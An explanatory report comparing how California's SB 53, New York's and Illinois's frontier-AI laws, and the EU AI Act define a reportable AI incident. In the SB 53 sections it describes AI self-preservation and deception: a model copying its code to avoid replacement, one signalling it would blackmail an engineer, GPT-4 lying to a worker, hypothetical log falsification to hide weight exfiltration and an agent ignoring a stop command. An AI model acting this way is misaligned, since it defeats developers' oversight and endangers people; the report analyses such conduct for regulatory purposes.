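# What counts as a reportable AI incident: catastrophic-risk laws and rights-based laws compared

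## What an incident-reporting duty is and what its definition decides

An AI incident-reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority, within a set time, about a defined kind of event involving artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act will require a company to report when a recruitment system it supplies screens out candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The same event is not reportable under California's law on the most capable AI models, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, because that law defines a "critical safety incident" as death, injury, catastrophe or a model dangerously deceiving its developer.

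A 2026 amendment postponed the start of the EU duty for hiring systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The difference will outlast that delay because it comes from the definitions. The duty's trigger is the set of conditions that make an event reportable. The authority learns of an event outside the trigger only if the company volunteers it or someone else raises it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition also affects what companies monitor and investigate.

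### Why governments collect incident reports

The European Commission wants the EU duty to serve as an early warning system, so that national authorities can spot harmful patterns before they spread and step in quickly with corrections. It also wants to hold providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, accountable for how their products work, and it hopes that visible oversight will build public trust. California's legislature states in the text of SB 53 that prompt reports allow the government to respond if an advanced model turns out to have capabilities that threaten the public.

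Testing before release cannot catch every harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) points out that new capabilities can surface after a model is in use, and that one general-purpose system can do harm in many settings. Reports from actual use let developers and investigators trace causes and prevent similar incidents.

Reports can also supply evidence for later rules. From January 2027, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the SB 53 reports, must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year. The legislature noted in the law that models from smaller companies may one day need legislation too, and the summaries are an obvious source of evidence for it.

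Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because someone who expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. Their main example of a system for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied the model with much less success, and only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part.

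Compulsory reporting to a regulator, by contrast, favours accountability, and it can change conduct. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care when they knew they would have to report breaches.

### The parts of a reporting duty

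Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, divide a reporting duty into four elements: a body to report to, a trigger, a period, and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that if any one is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. A comparison of laws needs to break the trigger down further, because that is where the laws differ most. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten AI incidents through a set of escalation rules and found that gaps in definitions affect every later step. An undefined harm cannot get a severity score, so it cannot cross a threshold.

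Leaving the penalty aside, a reporting duty has nine parts:

- Who must report: SB 53 puts the duty on the company that trained the model, while Israel's provisions put it on financial bodies and on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work.
- Which systems the duty covers: SB 53 reaches only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.
- What event or harm counts: under the World Health Organization's rules, a single case of smallpox is enough.
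- How severe it must be: the EU's law on digital resilience in finance uses figures, such as more than 100,000 affected clients.
- How closely the AI must have caused it: the European Commission's draft guidance accepts indirect causes, such as a faulty scan analysis that leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment.
- Whether near misses count: South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies call for a report even when a serious AI incident only "may occur".
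- How fast the report must arrive: a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts allows 72 hours, and India's cyber-incident rules allow six.
- To whom it goes: in California, to Cal OES.
- Who may read it: California exempts SB 53 reports from its public-records law.

Small choices in this list can have large effects. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this gap. Vague wording can also let companies avoid reporting. When the American road-safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the problems were safety matters, and one later recalled cars for the same faults. Wei and Heim use both cases to argue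 for clear and well-scoped thresholds. They also warn against setting them so low that an authority is overwhelmed by reports it cannot use, and the European Commission gives much the same reason for reading its own definition narrowly.

Governments that use an existing reporting channel for AI incidents also adopt that channel's conditions for when a report is required. Schwab and colleagues found this in India, Israel and South Korea, where AI incidents are reported under rules on cyber-attacks, money laundering, privacy or financial supervision. These channels are familiar, and the regulators already have powers over the firms. But an AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however much damage it does.

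### The OECD definition and near misses

The usual reference point for what an AI incident is comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote it after the organisation had taken stock of more than thirty standards, frameworks and laws. In their definition an AI incident is an event, or a run of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm, whether directly or indirectly. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

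- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual-property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broad. It counts damage to a person's reputation as harm to rights, and financial loss as harm to property. Harm can occur before release, for instance when a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. Perset and Aranda limit "serious" incidents to harms such as death, serious harm to health and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, but they allow that many small incidents can add up to a serious one. These definitions don't bind governments. The OECD meant the terms to be compatible across borders while each country decides which incidents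 it wants reported, and it has since built a common reporting form on them.

All four kinds require that harm has happened. Perset and Aranda classify a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as an "AI hazard", along with other circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions that do not make this distinction. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, includes any alleged "harm or near harm event". The AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, includes events that only potentially cause harm, and Dixon and Frase's proposal for compulsory reporting also counts near misses as incidents. The same event can therefore be an incident in a public database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

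In one of the ten cases in Gomez and colleagues, a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) left its database exposed. The resulting harm rated 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the weakness. A rule based only on realised harm would treat this as a moderate event and leave out most of what an authority would want to know about it.

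Near misses are also far more common than accidents, at least in medicine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for AI, and Wei and Heim offer the comparison only conditionally. If it holds even roughly, a duty that covers only harmful events would miss most of the available lessons. But a duty that also covers near misses would produce many more reports to sort, and might make people less candid. Most existing near-miss systems are voluntary, and safety researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

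Legislators have mostly left near misses out of reporting duties. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but they counted only duties triggered by actual harm, so they could have missed a rule that covers only near misses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines the term but largely leaves providers to decide whether a near miss is important enough to report. SB 53's clause on deceptive models is a partial exception among the American rules because it requires no injury.

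### Two approaches to the trigger

Under the catastrophe-focused approach, an event is reportable if it signals a kind of disaster that only a few developers could cause. SB 53 and the New York law that adopts its definition both use this approach. Under the rights-based approach, an event is reportable if any covered system has harmed people's safety or rights. The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" is of this type. It covers death, serious damage to health, infrastructure, property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The label "rights-based" is therefore a little narrow, because the EU definition also includes physical harm.

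In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers it had in mind. It said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Gomez and colleagues argue that some events warrant a report before any harm is confirmed, when the time to act is short, the likely damage is severe and irreversible, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, if a model helps someone with a weapon, the developer may see the conversation but never learn what came of it. A duty to report a short list of extreme events, placed on the few companies able to observe them, suits such cases well.

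The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a different purpose, stated in Article 1, of ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Harm to these does not depend on how much computation was used to train a model. A small credit-scoring program can reject every applicant from a certain neighbourhood. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, so the pattern may stay hidden unless the provider or the lender has to report it.

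It is unsettled whether one system should take reports of both safety and rights incidents. Most reporting systems in the nine industries that Wei and Heim reviewed do not accept both. Wei and Heim suggest that this is partly because, until recently, mainly people, and seldom machines, violated civil liberties. The two kinds of incident may also call for different responses. But they overlap in practice, as when a discriminatory output leads to a physical injury, and the EU has put both into a single requirement. Wei and Heim take no side and ask for more research.

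### How rare these duties are

The best count so far is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills of twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Japan, using the OECD's concept of a serious incident as their test. Of 105 records on incident reporting, 27 were operative provisions that impose or recommend some form of duty. The other 78 were confirmed absences, where a completed search found nothing. These figures count provisions and gaps in legal texts, so they do not show what share of countries has a duty. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no such provision of their own. Eight have none at all, and France and Germany have only what EU law gives them.

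Many of the 27 are weak, since nineteen state no consequence for failing to report and only three combine a deadline with a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law and the third is in the Brazilian court resolution. At the end of July 2026, no provider outside the EU had a binding duty in any of these jurisdictions to report serious AI incidents. India does require online intermediaries to report, but only for material connected with offences that another statute already obliges them to report.

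The study excludes the United States and China, so it does not cover SB 53. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used a looser measure that includes more than legal duties and found a similar pattern. Of the 24 countries it assessed, only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while about two thirds had them for setting and updating standards.

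Even the list of places with a compulsory reporting duty depends on how "incident" is defined. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted only the EU and California as of May 2026. Wei and Heim, writing before California's SB 53 became law, counted the EU and China. They included China because its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government. Such a duty can cover content that causes no harm in the OECD's sense and miss harmful failures that involve no illegal content.

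## California's "critical safety incident" and the state laws modelled on it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first American state to have a law specifically for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the Act concerns documents that developers must publish. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The duty to report incidents takes up one section, and a four-clause definition determines when it applies. Summaries of the law differ on whether property damage counts. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is clear on this point once the reader notices that it contains two definitions.

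The duty applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

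### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four clauses rely on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

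- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property.

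The listed pathways probably exclude more events than the numerical thresholds do. A cyberattack that costs $3 billion falls outside the second pathway if a criminal gang directs the model step by step, because people have supervised the attack. Ten thousand unconnected frauds that add up to $2 billion are not a single incident.

### The four clauses

The first clause concerns a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Under this clause, a developer must report unauthorized access to the weights, modification of them or exfiltration (copying them out) if it results in death or bodily injury. For example, the developer must report a theft if the thief strips out a frontier model's safeguards and uses it to disrupt a hospital's computers, and this injures a patient. If a foreign intelligence service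 copies the same weights and nobody has been harmed, this clause does not require a report, although many officials would want to hear about that theft at least as much as the first.

SB 53 also added a whistleblower protection chapter to California's Labor Code, with its own definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, weight theft counts if it leads to damage to property or loss of it. But the definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. It does not affect what a developer must report to Cal OES. For reporting, property matters only through the $1 billion figure in "catastrophic risk". The two definitions probably explain why summaries of the law disagree.

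Under the second clause, a developer must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. For example, a model might give a group expert-level help in making a nerve agent, which the group releases, killing 60 people. If the release instead seriously injured 50 people and killed nobody, the harm would be one person short of the threshold. It is less certain whether a developer must report an attack that could have killed thousands but killed ten. On the natural reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialized, because ten deaths is below the number in the Act's definition. A lawyer could argue that any harm flowing from such a risk is enough, and the definition does not expressly rule this out.

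The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. It would apply if an AI agent running warehouse machinery ignored a command to stop and a conveyor crushed a worker's hand, but not if the agent ignored the command and deleted a company's records, causing a $200 million loss. The injury need not be serious, unlike the injuries counted in the definition of catastrophic risk. The Act does not define "loss of control", so a developer could reasonably wonder whether an ordinary malfunction lasting a few seconds is covered.

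The fourth clause requires no harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that falsified its activity logs during routine work to hide that it was copying its own weights to an outside server would very likely meet the clause. If it did the same in a test built to tempt it, the developer would not have to report it. A model that falsely told engineers it had run a routine check would also probably fall outside the clause, because the lie would reveal little about the chance of a catastrophe.

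The exemption for tests is sensible because developers deliberately look for deception, and a duty to report every instance they found would give them a reason to look less hard. But it also excludes most of the evidence legislators had. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September 2025 hearing, described several models that had evaded oversight. GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight to get help passing a test meant to block bots. Another model, due for replacement, inserted its code where the new version was supposed to go. A version of Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. All of this happened in research settings, and GPT-4 deceived the worker rather than its developer, so probably none of these events would have to be reported today.

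SB 53's reporting duty can apply when only one person is hurt, or nobody is. A single injury is enough under the clauses on weights and loss of control, and the deception clause requires none. Journalists often describe SB 53 as a law about mass casualties or runaway machines. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, for example, explains it through the figures of 50 people and $1 billion and the idea of a model evading control. That description fits the published frameworks, which deal only with catastrophic risk, better than it fits the reporting duty. The duty is still narrow, as these accounts suggest, but mostly because the law limits which causes count, and only partly because of the number of victims. If one person dies after following a model's bad medical advice, the death is not reportable, because nobody has stolen weights or lost control of the model, and the same would be true of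 a thousand such deaths in separate conversations.

### Making a report

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public-safety agency, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee explained that police can respond faster than Cal OES, and that the developer would still have to send Cal OES its ordinary report afterwards.

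The report can be short. Cal OES must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The last item is useful because a company may run its strongest model for months before giving outsiders access. The Act doesn't require Cal OES to ask how many people were affected, what caused the failure or what the developer has done about it. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

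Every frontier developer has this duty, but the Act sets a civil penalty only for large frontier developers. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold and did not report an incident would break the law without facing that penalty. The Act also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

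Members of the public can use the same form. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. This split follows a recommendation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had convened. The group wanted compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, so that the state would have as much evidence as possible. But a member of the public has to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. An outsider who notices something strange can seldom show that it came from stolen weights, or that a model deceived its developer.

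The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that making some reports public could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

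Others will learn about incidents mainly through the anonymized annual summary that begins in 2027. It combines incidents, and Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The enacted text does not require Cal OES to make the summary public, although the committee described a duty to publish it. Because the law covers so few developers, the first summaries could contain very little. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nothing went wrong, that what went wrong did not meet the definition, or that a developer failed to report.

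Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules. The document must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard, and violates California law if it fails to meet it. Even a voluntary federal guideline can therefore have some legal force over a company that has opted for it. The federal standard need not require any report to California, so by designating one, the state could stop receiving incident reports directly from developers that follow it.

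SB 53 has two other channels through which the state can learn of events that the incident definition misses. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Employees who work on critical safety incidents can go to the Attorney General, with protection from retaliation, if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The state might learn of a theft of weights that has injured nobody through one of these channels. Neither replaces a prompt report, because the summaries follow a schedule and the disclosures depend on an employee's willingness to come forward.

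### How the definition narrowed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote its more ambitious predecessor, *SB 1047*, which the legislature passed in 2024. That bill used a different trigger, the "artificial intelligence safety incident". According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an event would have been reportable, even if nobody had been hurt, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of four ways: a model behaving autonomously without a user's request; the theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of its weights; a critical failure of the controls on it; or its unauthorized use to cause a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Inside Global Tech reported that developers would have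 had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General.

Newsom vetoed the bill and convened the working group. In July 2025, Wiener turned SB 53 into a bill on reporting and transparency, and its trigger still covered some events in which no one was injured. The Assembly committee's analysis for the 16 July hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), sets out that version and amendments that would have widened the trigger further. Most of the narrowing came in amendments of 5 September.

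| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025, with committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | If it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Autonomous behaviour that raised the risk | If it caused death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
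| Deception of the developer | No separate clause | Outside tests designed to elicit it | Also has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Critical failure of controls | If it raised the risk | No separate clause | No separate clause |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | No separate clause | Always | No separate clause |

The definition of catastrophic risk also changed, becoming broader in one respect and narrower in others. The committee's amendments lowered the threshold from more than 100 victims in the July bill to more than 50. Under the July bill, a model that only assisted in a cyberattack could count, and so could a "scheme, or course of conduct" lasting some time. The enacted version requires a single incident, and a cyberattack has to proceed without meaningful human oversight.

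The committee wrote in September that these and other changes addressed the opposition's concerns. One of the changes it listed narrowed certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. The committee did not explain this change further, but the letters it reproduced suggest some reasons.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told the committee in July that the definitions were vague and overlapped, and that "catastrophic risk" included dangers that existed long before frontier models, such as ransomware attacks on infrastructure. They asked the legislature to exclude publicly available information and immaterial contributions, and the final text does so. They also asked it to drop blackmail and theft by deception, but the final text kept these as extortion and theft by false pretense. Another trade association, Chamber of Progress, objected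 that companies might be investigated for what a model could enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. Requiring actual injury addresses this objection, because injury is easier to establish than a rise in risk.

The trade groups also had a more practical objection. Other companies adapt a developer's model and build products on it, and the original developer may not control the system that fails or even know about the failure. This is a real difficulty, especially with models whose weights anyone can download, and the enacted text only partly addresses it. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer does not breach it by failing to report an incident it doesn't know about. But the Act contains no general exemption for models that unrelated companies have modified, which the groups were still requesting in September.

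At the same time, they said the bill covered too few developers. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model, and argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and a coalition of technology-equity groups defended the bill. They wrote that companies were managing severe risks without any requirement to report serious incidents, and that reports would add to the unclear but growing evidence for some of these risks. They favored the "tightly defined" list because it kept the burden on developers low. Anthropic, a frontier developer, wrote in support in September that the bill would legally require practices many companies already followed, and that without it, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

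The narrower definition has advantages. A company can tell fairly easily whether someone has been injured, and Cal OES will not have to sort through hundreds of minor security events. But it seems to have a serious drawback for weight theft. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and the harm may come months later and in another country. By then the developer may be unable to connect an injury to the theft, and so would never have to report it. The committee said the mechanism should identify harms before they escalate into catastrophes, and a report of the theft itself would serve that aim much better. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. This is accurate for the reporting trigger, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a risk had grown, while SB 53 mostly requires one after someone has been hurt.

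From 2027, the Act requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty does not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", so the legislature will have to take up any change to the reporting trigger without a recommendation from this yearly review.

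### Why the definition leaves out rights

Neither SB 1047 nor the versions of SB 53 in the committee's two analyses had a clause on discrimination, privacy or other rights, so legislators did not remove these harms during the 2025 negotiations. The analyses give no explicit reason for the absence of such a clause. Nobody asks for one in the letters they reproduce, although the bill's supporters included Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and several labour unions.

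The committee's September analysis lists bias, privacy violations and copyright infringement among the risks that have already had effects in the real world. It describes loss of human control and widespread harm by malicious actors as "less-established". The legislature required reporting for these less-established risks but not for the ones already causing harm.

The most likely explanation is the working group's idea of marginal risk. The group advised policymakers to ask whether foundation models present risks beyond those already known from earlier technology, such as search engines. The committee applied this test to the three pathways in "catastrophic risk" and argued that each involves something that used to require expert knowledge, such as designing a pathogen or launching a large cyberattack. Discrimination in hiring or lending does not fit this description, since employers and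 lenders discriminated long before frontier models existed. The committee did not draw this conclusion itself; it is an inference from the committee's reasoning.

In practice, a rights clause in SB 53 would also not have covered most of the software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, because much of it is far below the Act's computing threshold. California has dealt with some other harms separately, for instance by requiring operators of companion chatbots to file reports.

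When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The EU uses similar criteria to decide which systems are high-risk. Newsom did not mention incident reports when making this criticism, and SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on the largest models, which he had objected to, but imposed much lighter duties.

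### New York: a shorter deadline and a dropped definition

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The original version had a broader reporting trigger than SB 53. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes a test that required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, much like the one in SB 1047. A theft of model weights that made a mass-casualty attack more likely could have met this test before anyone was hurt.

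Governor Kathy Hochul did not want New York and California to have different regimes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's whole text with California's or to veto it. Hochul and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that adopted much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* reports that she approved the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes. The amending act, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the first version of the article and replaced it with a new one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

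New York adopted California's definition but requires developers to report within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the 72-hour deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Under the official text, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company cannot postpone its report by extending an internal investigation. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when a suspicion becomes a discovery. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

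Reports in New York will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. According to Fisher Phillips, the office will also register developers, charge them fees to fund its work, issue regulations and guidance, and publish annual reports on AI safety risks. Like Cal OES, it can approve federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting. It may also be able to clarify terms such as "loss of control" through its regulations, whereas Cal OES's explicit power to make rules under the incident section of SB 53 concerns only federal equivalents. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research on AI models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

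### Illinois: two recipients and outside audits

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which both chambers had passed almost unanimously. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines catastrophic risk using California's thresholds of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also keeps the exclusions for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and immaterial contributions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement presents the law as a response to "catastrophic risks", so Illinois had the same purpose as California and did not try to cover rights.

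Illinois took its deadline from New York. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a developer has 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Ordinary reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. A prosecutor will therefore see every report from the start, whereas in California Cal OES receives reports and may pass them on. This could make enforcement easier, but it could also make companies more guarded in what they write, since Wei and Heim found a tension between learning and accountability in other industries.

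Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 53 included such a requirement in July 2025 but no longer did by September. The audits cover a developer's compliance, and the developer must send a redacted report to the same two recipients. An auditor with access to internal records might find an incident that the company had wrongly judged not to be reportable. However, the audits will start later than most of the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wilson Sonsini notes that the framework and audit provisions take effect separately, and Davis Wright Tremaine gives 1 January 2028 as the date for the frameworks.

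Crowell & Moring reads the three states' laws as covering any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer. From January 2027, a developer with a qualifying incident will usually have to report it to California, New York and Illinois, and the 72-hour limit will in practice replace California's 15 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. New York and Illinois require faster reports than California and send them to agencies with different powers, but neither state requires a developer to report a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

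## The EU duty to report serious incidents from high-risk AI systems, including rights infringements

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to a national regulator, however small the system is. The Act decides who must report mostly by what a system is for, whereas California, New York and Illinois decide by how much computation went into a model. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

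Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows two ways a system can count as high-risk. It may be used in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Or it may be a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. The Act lets providers register some systems in the eight areas as not high-risk, and Article 73's reporting duty does not cover those.

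### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

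A single death is enough to make an incident reportable, and the Act does not list particular ways in which the AI must have led to it. All four clauses of the definition require that the harm has happened, so a near miss is not reportable.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay, and a psychological illness that stops a person from functioning day to day. Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This threshold is low compared with SB 53's $1 billion. The infrastructure clause is much harder to meet. A blackout that engineers repair overnight would probably not qualify, but the loss of a substation that takes years to replace would.

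The Act does not define "incident". The Commission's examples are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A malfunction includes any failure to perform as well as the provider promised in its technical documentation.

The Commission proposes that an incident "directly or indirectly" causes harm if, without the incident, the harm would not have occurred in the form it did, or probably would not have. This applies even when a human decision comes between the incident and the harm. For example, if a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a bank officer then refuses the loan, the system has indirectly caused the refusal. The same applies if a hospital system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor therefore misses an illness that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

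The Commission would limit this duty to systems used as intended or misused in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. If an employer ranked job applicants with software designed to mark school exams, the provider could argue that any discrimination came from a use it could not reasonably have foreseen.

### From awareness to correction

Once a provider becomes aware of a serious incident, it must establish whether its system caused the harm. It must report the incident as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where that was, the report goes to the authority of the country where the deployer has its business.

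The text of *Article 73* also sets outer limits, which apply even if the provider is still looking for the cause.

| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, including most rights infringements | 15 days |

A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission says the two-day limit applies only if the event is also a serious incident. This limit matters for rights because providers often sell the same software across Europe. If a recruitment tool rejects women in Germany, Spain and Poland for the same reason, its provider might have two days to report it instead of 15. However, the Commission's examples of collective interests are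 the environment, public health and democratic institutions, so the applicants' interest in equal treatment might not count.

The reporting deadlines run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A provider could therefore lose part of its reporting time before it learns of the incident. To reduce this risk, the Act requires deployers to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's duties, including reporting the incident. SB 53 places no duty on businesses that use a model.

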